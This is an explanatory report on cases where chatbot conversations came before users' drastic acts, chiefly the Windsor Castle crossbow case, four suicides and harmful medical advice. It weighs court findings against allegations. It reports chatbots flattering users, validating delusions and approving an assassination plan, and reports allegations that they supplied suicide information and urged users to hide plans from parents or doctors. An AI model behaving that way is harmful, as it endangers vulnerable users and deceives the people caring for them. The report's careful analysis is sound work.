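# Cases in which chatbot conversations came before users' drastic acts

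## What counts as a case, and how good the records are

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a British teenager, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot had encouraged his plan. Jonathan Gavalas came to treat Google's chatbot Gemini as a romantic partner and later killed himself. His family has sued Google. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* mentions, for comparison, another man who became psychotic from bromide poisoning after following bad medical advice from a chatbot.

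These chatbots only produced words, on a screen or through a speaker, and people carried out the acts. It matters to courts and doctors whether a system that outputs only text can bring about serious acts through the people who read it. The answer also bears on an argument in AI safety that a capable enough system could gain power through any output at all.

In this report, a case is a person who talked with such a chatbot, usually at length, and then did something drastic, such as attacking someone, attempting suicide, changing medication or leaving a family. The definition requires only that the conversations came before the act. Whether they had anything to do with it is disputed.

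### How chatbots write, and why they tend to agree

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The program takes in the conversation so far, picks a likely next piece, adds it and repeats the process until the reply is complete. No step in this loop checks the reply against the facts, and every later reply is based partly on the user's own words. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral* that the program starts a new conversation in the role of a polite assistant, but a user can lead it into a very different role without meaning to.

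Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends or partners, and general assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for questions, drafting and other tasks. Some users treat general assistants as companions too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of their chats were with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and all 19 expressed a friendly or romantic bond with the chatbot.

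Both kinds of chatbot are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user regardless of the truth. The usual explanation is how they are trained. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then often adjust it toward replies that people prefer. In this last stage, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. If people prefer agreement, replies that agree with the user get higher scores.

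Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on human preferences.) In an idealized version of the method, the trained model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

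where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this stage, $r$ is the learned reward, $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes toward reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of whatever the reward favors. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have, on average, a larger value of $e^{\beta r}$ than the correcting ones.

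The reward comes from human comparisons of replies. Suppose that raters, shown an agreeing reply and a correcting reply, choose the agreeing one 73 times in 100. The most widely used statistical model of such choices then puts the agreeing reply one unit of reward ahead. If a language model agreed with a certain false claim 30% of the time before this stage, it will agree about 54% of the time afterward with $\beta = 1$, and about 76% with $\beta = 2$. If it agreed only 1% of the time, because it had learned the fact well, it will still agree less than 3% of the time with $\beta = 1$. These numbers are invented and assume equal reward for all replies of the same kind. Agreement shifts most on claims where the model's replies were already mixed, and a user's private theory about the universe or the neighbors is likely to be among them. In computational tests, Shapira and colleagues found that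 reward gaps were common and that they shifted behavior in every configuration tried.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to a combination of adjustments, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company judged that together these adjustments had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, but users in the trial liked the new version and OpenAI released it.

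Approval training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting studies by separating two behaviors. Every model deferred to claims in the prompt straight after pre-training. Dropping an earlier answer because the user objected was largely absent at that point, but it appeared in every model that had gone through the later stages.

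The second behavior more closely matches the case of someone who spends an evening arguing a chatbot out of its doubts. But "later stages" includes training on example answers as well as on preferences, and neither team could test GPT-4o itself at each stage. The evidence supports the claim that training on approval can amplify sycophancy, sometimes sharply, in models that have already picked up a good deal of it elsewhere.

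### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. A person can have a delusion without the other symptoms, which seems to be true in many of the reported chatbot cases. The press uses "AI psychosis" to mean psychosis or delusions linked to chatbot use, but it is not a formal diagnosis. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because "AI psychosis" implies that AI is the cause, which nobody has established.

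Psychiatrists described patients who believed in an "influencing machine" as early as 1919, and later patients heard the radio or television addressing them. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, notes in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that a doctor can convincingly tell such a patient that television is a one-way medium. Chatbots, by contrast, do reply, which led to the idea of a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising as the chatbot affirms it.

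Not every case involves a delusion. Someone who follows wrong medical advice may just have trusted a bad source, and a decision to die doesn't have to be based on a false belief about the world.

### From message to outcome

For text to bring about an act, a message has to reach the user, the user has to form a belief or intention and act on it, and the act has to have its effect. The process can fail at any step. The chatbot may refuse or reply with a crisis line number. The user may laugh at an absurd claim. A user who believes the claim may still do nothing, since delusions differ greatly in how far they shape behavior. The act may also fail, as it did for Chail, who never reached the queen.

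Illness, lack of sleep and isolation also make a belief easier to form, and a relative who notices in time can stop the act. The conversation itself reinforces the belief, because the user includes it in the next message and the chatbot's next reply builds on it.

Records tend to document the conversation and the act better than what the user believed in between. Chat logs preserve the messages, and police reports or hospital files describe the act. The user's beliefs have to be inferred from the messages, which may include jokes, fiction or role-play.

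The text can contribute in four ways.

| Role | What the text does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Originating | It is where the idea of the act, or the belief behind it, came from | A man asks why he is always tired, reads in the reply that his wife is drugging his tea, and moves out |
| Reinforcing | It strengthens an idea, belief or resolve that the user already had | A woman who suspects her colleagues of spying reads that she is right, and resigns |
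| Assisting | It gives practical help with an act the user has already chosen | A man who has decided to leave his family gets a draft of the farewell letter |
| Restraining | It discourages the act or helps to stop it | A woman about to stop her medication reads that she should ring her doctor first, and rings |

One conversation can contain all four roles. The originating role is the hardest to show, because that requires knowing what the user was thinking before the first message, where the log begins.

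Torous and two co-authors have published a different scheme, which sorts cases by the chatbot's part in an illness. The chatbot can be a catalyst (symptoms appear in someone with no history of psychosis), an amplifier (existing symptoms get worse), a co-author (a developing story encourages risky action) or the object of the delusion. Catalyst and amplifier correspond roughly to originating and reinforcing. The object category has no counterpart among the four roles, since a person can build a delusion around a chatbot whose replies contributed nothing to it. Their scheme also has no category for restraint, which a scheme about acts needs.

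Researchers can at least measure whether a chatbot's written replies discourage harm. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the next reply. The replies in the original logs scored 25.0% for discouraging harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 63.2%, and a small Chinese model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 5.0%. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers gave the model another 350 earlier messages. No user read these new replies, so their effect on what people do is unknown.

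### Findings, records and allegations

Claims about these cases come in three grades. A finding is something a court or official body has decided. A record is something visible in a log or document that outsiders have read. An allegation is something one party to a dispute asserts.

Each claim in a case is graded separately, because a single lawsuit may contain an undisputed date of death, a few quoted messages and a theory of why the person died, which deserve different degrees of trust. Quoted messages need particular care until outsiders can read the surrounding conversation, because one side chose them, perhaps from thousands. A grade also covers only what the source establishes. A full log can prove that a chatbot sent a certain sentence without proving that the sentence changed anything, and a court can find a defendant guilty without deciding what he would have done if he had never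 opened the app.

Even when a chat log is complete, machine counts from it are rough unless people check them. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages in the chat-log study, too many to read by hand, so they used a language model to label them. The model marked 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two of the researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82. They also confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as expressing suicidal thoughts.

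### Why "before" is weaker than "because"

A time-stamped log can show that a conversation came before an act, but it can't show whether the user would have done the same thing without the conversation.

Sarma gives an example of an early sign that is not a cause. One of his patients with bipolar disorder starts taking many showers early in manic episodes, but the showers do not cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use may likewise be a sign that an episode has begun, with delusions appearing in the chat because the person now spends the day there. Sarma also raises the possibility that the episode was coming anyway and the chatbot made it worse or brought it on sooner. That would still be a real effect, since a crisis could arrive a year early or end in a death instead of a hospital stay.

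Torous makes a similar distinction between two kinds of case that can look much alike from outside. Someone who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers will probably go on to develop schizophrenia even if a relative takes the chatbot away. But someone with a well-managed illness who stays awake night after night because of an invented romance might have stayed well without it.

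The remaining alternative explanation is coincidence. ChatGPT alone has had more than 800 million weekly users, and in a group that large, some people will attempt suicide in any given week regardless of what they typed to the chatbot. An event's base rate is how often it would happen in a population without the cause being studied.

Better evidence can clarify a chatbot's role without settling it. In the first published clinical case of new-onset psychosis associated with a chatbot, the patient relapsed after she went back to the chatbot, which suggests it may have contributed. But Augustin and colleagues note that she had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, and one patient's history is not enough to separate the effects of the two.

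### How cases come to light

Cases reach the public through a few channels, none of which provides a representative sample. A lawsuit needs someone willing to sue, a lawyer who sees a claim and, usually, some surviving messages. The number of complaints also doesn't measure the number of people harmed. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on the same day, alleging a range of illegal conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits shared the same counsel and contained large identical passages.

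Press coverage reports cases and also leads more people to come forward. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man, James, who read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions, recognized himself in it and contacted the support group it mentioned, the Human Line. The group had about 200 members by January 2026. James now helps moderate it, as does Allan Brooks, who helped found it. NPR (2026) reported that Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

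Researchers have drawn on the same pool of people. Many of the 19 people in the chat-log study came from the support group, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers call their sample unrepresentative, and they excluded logs that were not in English or showed no signs of delusion. *DelusionEval* uses conversations from the same collection for its replay tests. The same person can therefore appear as a news story, a group member, a plaintiff and a research participant, so four sources may describe only one case.

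After reading the news, Torous expected a wave of such patients at his clinic, but it did not come. He warns that press accounts may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context. However, he may also miss some cases, because people who die or go to prison may never reach his clinic.

The companies hold the most evidence. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a number that NPR could not verify. The estimate may well be right, but it is closer to an allegation than to a record because it comes from a defendant and rests on logs that outsiders have not read. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share anonymized data on harmful episodes, including borderline ones that ended without reported harm. Sarma's group is instead inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs, so that researchers can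 compare them with what the clinic knows of each patient's mental health. That could also help with the cases now most likely to be missing, in which a chatbot's reply talked someone out of an act, since those people have nothing to sue over and reporters have little reason to call them.

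## The Windsor Castle crossbow case, as the court found it

Chail's case is better documented than most because it reached a criminal court. There was no trial because he pleaded guilty in February 2023 to attempting to injure or alarm the monarch (an offense under the Treason Act 1842), having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. But his sentence depended on how ill he had been and when his illness began. Three psychiatrists gave conflicting answers over six days at the Central Criminal Court in London (the Old Bailey). *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), delivered on 5 October, sets out the evidence and the judge's conclusions.

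According to those remarks, Chail told one of the psychiatrists that the figures he called angels, including the one he met through the chatbot, had encouraged him but had never told him to assassinate the Queen. He had also bought the crossbow before he opened the app. Some of the press coverage gives a different impression. The headline of *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023) puts the chatbot's encouragement first. In the headline of *Moment police stop crossbow attacker* (Booth, 2023), Chail claims that his AI girlfriend told him to do it.

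### The order of events

Chail was 19 at the time and had worked in a supermarket. He traced his anger to a 2018 family trip to Amritsar, the Indian city where British troops fired on a crowd in 1919. He said he decided in early 2021 to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the massacre but also to give his life a purpose. Around April 2021, when his hopes of joining the Army fell through, he began to believe that he was a Sith Lord, one of the villains of the *Star Wars* films.

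Hilliard gives these dates:

| Date (2021) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan, by his own later account |
| February to April | He applies to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Ministry of Defence Police and the Army |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" (the Queen usually spent Christmas at Sandringham) |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
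| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates a companion called Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
| 11 December | He says he will probably die achieving his purpose; Sarai replies that it wants to prevent that and that his purpose is to live |
| 13 December | He asks if he is mad, delusional or insecure; Sarai replies that it does not think so |
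| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 21 December | He records a video announcing the attack |
| 22 December | He asks if he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him; he books a train to Windsor |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day; Sarai replies that it would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |
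| 25 December | Police arrest him in the private grounds of the castle, shortly after 8 a.m. |

The date when the plan began is less certain than some of the others because it rests on Chail's word, and his account was unreliable. In his journal, kept as a draft email, he traced the idea back to his school years, but he also noted that he would remove the parts where he was lying. Both sides accepted that he may have rewritten entries to fit a story. One of the psychiatrists, Jonathan Hafferty, suspected that Chail had altered parts to suggest he had always meant to take revenge.

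He later told another psychiatrist, Christian Brown, that his earlier accounts were exaggerated and that he had planned the attack for only two or three months. Even by that account, he began planning in September or October, well before he joined Replika. The evidence of his September searches and November purchase does not depend on what he told the psychiatrists.

### What the chatbot wrote

BreakingNews.ie reported that the prosecution's psychiatrist, Nigel Blackwood, had assessed 5,280 messages from the chat log, or about 220 a day. Newsio's *How AI could transform the future of crime*, a reprint of a Sky News report, puts the total above 6,000. Many of the messages were sexual. The public has seen only a small part of the exchange, mostly lines that the prosecution read out in court or, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, shared with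 journalists.

In those extracts Sarai's replies are short and warm, and go along with what Chail says. When he asked if it still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." He asked why, and it answered, "I know that you are very well trained." According to the NZ Herald, he also asked whether he could still manage it if the Queen was at Windsor and not at Sandringham, where he thought his chances were better. Sarai replied, "We have to find a way." These replies express approval but contain no argument for killing anyone, and no reasons that Chail had not supplied himself.

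The two discouraging replies are just as brief, and both concern Chail's own death. No reply in the remarks or the press reports objects to killing the Queen.

Replika offers a partial explanation for the approval in an undated post about safety. The company designed its model to align with the user and trained it partly on users' upvotes, which it concedes can make the model agree too much.

The post may also help explain why the replies resisted Chail's own death but not the murder he planned. It describes a filter that sorts messages into five classes, including self-harm, and a stock of carefully chosen replies for that class. Such a filter could catch a user's talk of dying and miss his talk of murder. But the post mentions ChatGPT, so the company wrote it at least eleven months after the arrest, and the filter also has an "unsafe" class that might have covered threats. The chatbot may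 also have been echoing Chail. He had just written that dying was part of his purpose, and the reply used his own word.

### Where the psychiatrists disagreed

Hafferty treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, from February to November 2022, and Brown treated him there after that. Blackwood interviewed him once, for four hours, and read the records.

They disagreed most sharply about psychosis. Hafferty thought that Chail had gradually lost contact with reality before the attack and that illness had critically impaired his judgment. Brown diagnosed a first episode of psychosis around the time of the offenses, with a more limited effect on his ability to make rational choices. Blackwood found no psychosis. Chail had described seeing and hearing four figures, three men and a woman. Blackwood considered these pseudo-hallucinations, meaning that Chail recognized them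 as unreal, could call them up when he wanted and used them to feel less lonely. He also pointed to the careful planning and, as BBC (2023) reported, to Chail's apologies, which he thought a person experiencing powerful psychosis would not make. Brown replied, according to Booth, that psychotic people quite commonly go on functioning to some degree and that Chail was an extremely polite person.

The chat log contains evidence both for and against the view that Chail knew he was talking to software. On 18 December he wrote that Sarai loved him only because it was programmed to, and asked how much of it had been a lie. The chatbot replied that it was "a robot through and through." The next day it told him that their love was real. Blackwood's written opinion was that Chail could still recognize that he was dealing with an AI, but the BBC's *Windsor crossbow intruder sent sex texts to chatbot*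 reports that Blackwood was "neutral" on the question by the July hearing. The prosecutor, Alison Morgan, argued that Chail knew all along and was testing what the technology could do, according to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*. Hafferty replied that a rational person would not call a chatbot an angel.

Brown's evidence makes the two positions easier to reconcile. He thought that Chail took the chatbot for "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai". Someone who believes that can know he is typing to a program and still be deluded about who is answering through it. The belief would also explain why a plain statement that Sarai was a robot had so little effect. Hilliard agreed that Chail had tested reality at times, but found that he did not accept the results and still expected to join Sarai after death.

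The psychiatrists disagreed much less about whether the chatbot had strengthened Chail's intent. Blackwood, who thought him sane, wrote that its supportive programming may have bolstered his intentions. Brown thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to have given. According to Newsio's report, Hafferty told the court that some of the "semi-random answers" had arguably pushed Chail toward the attack.

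All three experts said this, but each of them hedged, and Hafferty prefaced his comments by saying that the replies made difficult reading when you knew the outcome. Neither side had much reason to test the point. It supported the defense's picture of a vulnerable young man egged on by a machine, and the prosecution had already told the court that the messages bolstered his resolve.

### What the judge decided

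Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December. One of his reasons was that Chail went on experiencing Sarai in hospital until he started antipsychotic medication, and was distressed at the prospect of losing her. If Chail had controlled the figure, as Blackwood thought, he could have summoned her back. The judge also accepted that Chail was autistic, again contrary to Blackwood's view, and that he had been depressed, which made him calmer about dying.

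The judge was sure that Chail had not been psychotic when he applied to the police and the armed forces, partly to get close to the royal family. He said the psychosis began in September at the earliest, though he could not be certain of the date. The idea of killing the Queen therefore came before the psychosis, which then attached itself to preoccupations he already had. The Journal's *Man who broke into Windsor Castle with crossbow* reports that the judge found Chail had also bought his equipment and done his research before he became unwell, but the judge's remarks do not go that far. Chail got the crossbow in November, and both Broadmoor doctors thought he was already psychotic when he made the September searches.

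Hilliard gave weight to three beliefs that Chail held by Christmas: that avenging injustice was his life's purpose, that he was or was becoming a Sith Lord called Darth Chailus, and that he could reach Sarai through the chatbot and would join her after death. Only the belief about Sarai involved Replika, and the other two had been developing for months.

The judge concluded that Chail's responsibility was still significant, and he reduced the term for each offense by only about a sixth because of mental disorder. On the Treason Act charge, this cut 80 months to 66, and a one-third reduction for the guilty plea left 44. With 16 months for the weapon and 48 for the threats, the total came to nine years, plus five years on extended licence, a period of supervised release. Brown had recommended a hospital order alone, but the judge made a "hybrid" order, under which Chail stays at Broadmoor until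 he has had the treatment he needs and then moves to prison. His time in hospital counts toward the sentence.

The mitigating factors that Hilliard listed were Chail's age, his remorse, his clean record and his mental disorder. The conversations with Sarai mattered only as evidence of the disorder, not as a separate reason to reduce the sentence. The judge recorded the messages and the experts' opinions on them, but he did not find in his conclusions that the chatbot had strengthened Chail's intent.

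The court also did not have to consider whether Replika's maker bore any responsibility. English criminal law would have offered little basis for finding that it did. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, the official review of Britain's terrorism laws, Hall (2025) points out that a chatbot cannot commit an offense and that a person cannot conspire with one. He calls Chail's the one "terrorism-adjacent" case of chatbot radicalization, and notes that the chatbot was a virtual girlfriend that nobody had built to recruit terrorists.

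### The four roles

The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. He had searched for the Queen's Christmas whereabouts at least two months before he joined Replika. By the time he joined, he had owned the crossbow for 23 days, and he had tried to get a gun before that.

The expected reunion with Sarai is a harder case because it mattered to Chail. He told Brown that being with her in the afterlife was quite a big motive, and he cannot have held that belief about a Replika companion before December. But the belief drew on older experiences. He told hospital staff that he had heard a female voice since childhood and believed that the voice and the app were the same person. According to the remarks, he also raised the subject of meeting after death himself, on 11 December, and the chatbot agreed on Christmas Eve.

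Good evidence suggests that the chatbot **reinforced** Chail's thinking, though the judge made no finding on this. In the log, it approved of his plan, reassured him about his sanity and promised to love him whatever he did. Three experts thought it may have had an effect, and Chail said that the angels had reinforced his thoughts. This fits clinical records, in which chatbots mostly worsen symptoms that a patient already has.

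The exchange closest to an actual step was on 22 December, when Sarai reassured Chail about going early and he booked his train. Hilliard does not say which came first that day. Chail had already announced what he was going to do in the video he recorded the day before.

The evidence that the chatbot assisted Chail is thin. Hafferty told the court that the chatbot seemed at times to be giving guidance about the location, and Chail's journal mentions that the chatbot, Sarai, had said his target would be at a castle. But the chatbot had no inside knowledge of the Queen's plans, so at most it guessed correctly. Chail did not need inside knowledge, because ITV News' *Queen cancels plans to celebrate Christmas at Sandringham* (2021) had announced on 20 December, two days before he booked his ticket, that she would stay at Windsor.

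Chail told police in February 2022 that while he was hiding in what he saw as the perfect position, he began to think about what he was doing and remembered being told earlier that month that his purpose was to live. He said he realized he was not a killer and walked out toward the officer. Hilliard accepted this account, writing in his conclusions that Chail remembered Sarai's words "and so he abandoned his plan". This is the only place in those conclusions where Hilliard says that something the chatbot wrote changed what Chail did, and the effect was the opposite of the one reported in the headlines.

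The log supports part of Chail's account. It contains a message telling him that his purpose was to live, and its date, 11 December, fits his memory of when he received it. No such record supports his account of what he was thinking on Christmas morning. He gave that account two months later, before he had started antipsychotic medication and only weeks after telling staff that Sarai was still with him, so he may have been inclined to credit her with changing his mind. Four minutes before the arrest, he had sent out the video with a message that his death was near. When the officer spoke to him, he said twice that he was there to kill the Queen, which would be odd if he had just decided against it. In *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty*, the Crown Prosecution Service thanked the police for intervening and did not mention a change of heart.

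The judge's acceptance is a finding, but he had little reason to probe it. He included it in a list of things that showed how far Chail had lost touch with reality, alongside the mask and the wish to be buried in costume. The restraint also looks smaller in light of Hafferty's evidence. Hafferty doubted that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen, because Chail expected the guards to shoot him first and was surprised to get as far as he did.

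If the finding is right, the restraining message probably worked for the same reason that the encouraging ones did. Chail believed that an angel was speaking to him through the app, so a sentence about his purpose could strongly influence him either to act or to hold back.

### What would have happened without Replika

Chail had a target and a weapon before he joined the chatbot app, and in an email he tried to send his sister early on Christmas morning, he wrote that not much could have stopped him. He would therefore probably have made some kind of attempt without the chatbot. It is much less clear whether he would have done so that Christmas, or whether he would have given himself up, because the chatbot encouraged him but also wrote the sentence that he said stopped him.

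Other influences would have remained. In *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Allen (2025) compares Chail with John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver* and one of its actors. Allen argues that a chatbot, unlike a film, adapts to the person and so can confirm whatever he brings to it. That seems to describe the log accurately. But by the time he met Sarai, Chail had already built an identity and much of a mission out of a film series, which could not adapt to him.

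He also wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. Without a chatbot to confide in, he might have told a friend or relative who could have raised the alarm, but it seems more likely that he would have told nobody. By his own account, he had kept the secret for months before he downloaded the app.

Chail did not give evidence in court, as was his right, so no barrister could ask him which of the messages he had believed, or whether he would have taken the train on 22 December if Sarai had told him to wait. His account comes from an edited journal and a series of interviews that do not quite agree. In April 2022 he told staff at Broadmoor that after his arrest he had made everything sound "bigger than it was". In February 2023 he told Brown he thought he would probably not have committed the offense if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him the job.

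## Suicides and medical decisions: what lawsuits allege and courts have ruled

Chail survived, so three psychiatrists could ask him what he had believed, and a judge could weigh his answers. That isn't possible when the user has died, and the evidence in the cases below consists mostly of messages, usually chosen by grieving relatives or their lawyers. Much of it comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A judge deciding whether a suit may go ahead assumes the complaint's claims are true without testing them.

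### Four suicides

| Person | Chatbot | Length of use | Death | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man in his thirties | "Eliza", on the companion app Chai | Six weeks | Early 2023 | No known lawsuit |
| Sewell Setzer, 14, Florida | A *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI | About ten months | February 2024 | Companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine, 16, California | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | About seven months | April 2025 | Pending |
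| Christian Faith Madison, 29, Alabama | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | About six months | June 2025 | Pending |

The Belgian man had become extremely anxious about climate change. After his death, his widow showed the chat log to journalists, but only a few lines have been published. By her account, he proposed a bargain in which he would sacrifice himself and Eliza, the chatbot, would save the planet. In the published lines, Eliza asked why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and told him that they would live together in paradise. If the widow is right about who proposed the bargain, the chatbot reinforced the idea but did not introduce it. She believes he would still be alive without the conversations. She knew him far better than any outsider, but nobody can check that belief against the log. Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the company began to show a supportive message under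 conversations on unsafe topics.

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that her son became intensely attached to a chatbot modeled on Daenerys Targaryen and withdrew from the people around him. He had expressed suicidal thoughts, and in messages published by the *New York Times* in October 2024, the chatbot told him not to talk about hurting himself. In their last exchange, it asked him to "come home" to it as soon as possible. Garcia reads this as an invitation to die, but it could also be an ordinary line of romantic role-play from a program that did not connect "home" with death. The words may have had the same effect on him either way, but the two readings imply different faults in the product. Like Chail's Sarai, the chatbot objected to an open statement about dying and then went along with a veiled one.

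Character.AI expressed condolences and announced new safety features. It also said that Setzer had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies to make them more sexually explicit, which the app allowed users to do. That claim does not concern the final exchange, but it means that users may have edited the replies in a Character.AI log. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the company later barred users under 18 from open-ended chat.

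Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts by November. In a complaint that quotes the conversations at length, his parents allege that the replies encouraged him to think positively until January 2025, then began giving him information about suicide methods. Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege ChatGPT helped him write a suicide note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. They further allege that OpenAI did nothing even though its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages.

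The exchange that matters most for causation came about two weeks before Adam died, when he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room for his family to find so that they would stop him. In the reply his parents quote, the chatbot urged him not to leave it out.

In its November 2025 answer, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI stated that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that a full reading of the log shows this. The company wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, had reached out to people who, he said, ignored him, and had broken the terms of use.

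Both accounts of the log could be accurate. Seven months of conversation can include both a hundred referrals to help and replies that undercut them, and no one can tell from the number of referrals what ChatGPT wrote when Adam was wavering. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot compare its reading with the parents' selection. The company has separately conceded that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. In the *DelusionEval* tests, a longer history likewise made newer models worse at discouraging self-harm.

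OpenAI's argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is a good reply to the claim that ChatGPT gave Adam the idea, but a much weaker one to the claim that ChatGPT strengthened his resolve, gave him practical help or steered him away from his parents.

Madison's family filed a lawsuit in California in June 2026, and the case became public in July. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Madison started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses, and that the conversations later deepened. Her family alleges that GPT-4o fed grandiose religious delusions and so encouraged her to die. Dupré's headline includes the quotation "You are not delusional... You are prophetic", and another quotation below it presents suicide as surrender. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

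If the chatbot sent the first line in answer to a real doubt, Madison had questioned her own belief and the chatbot dismissed her question. Chail asked Sarai nearly the same thing and got a similar answer. But the quoted words do not show where the belief began.

### Medical advice without a delusion

Some people came to harm by following what seemed like ordinary advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him and soon began to hallucinate. He recovered with treatment.

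Bromide caused this man's psychosis, not the conversation, which only had to lead him to change an ingredient. His doctors never saw the chat, so his own account is the only evidence of what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes his story plausible, but it doesn't show what he had typed, and the same answer could be appropriate for a question about cleaning products.

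Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT encouraged him to take a prescription sedative for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. He had also been drinking. Nelson was already using drugs and had been asking the chatbot about them for years, so the dispute is about a single piece of advice.

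Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer who had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) puts her use of ChatGPT in 2025 at more than 1,500 messages a week. She felt that her seizure drug, lamotrigine, slowed her thinking, and she asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose. She died in February 2026.

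Her parents sued on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping the drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports an alleged reduction from 400 milligrams a day to zero and notes that no court has tested the claim that it contributed to her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the parents' argument that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. According to IBTimes UK, they also contend that OpenAI set a hard limit to protect copyright but let users override its medical guidance.

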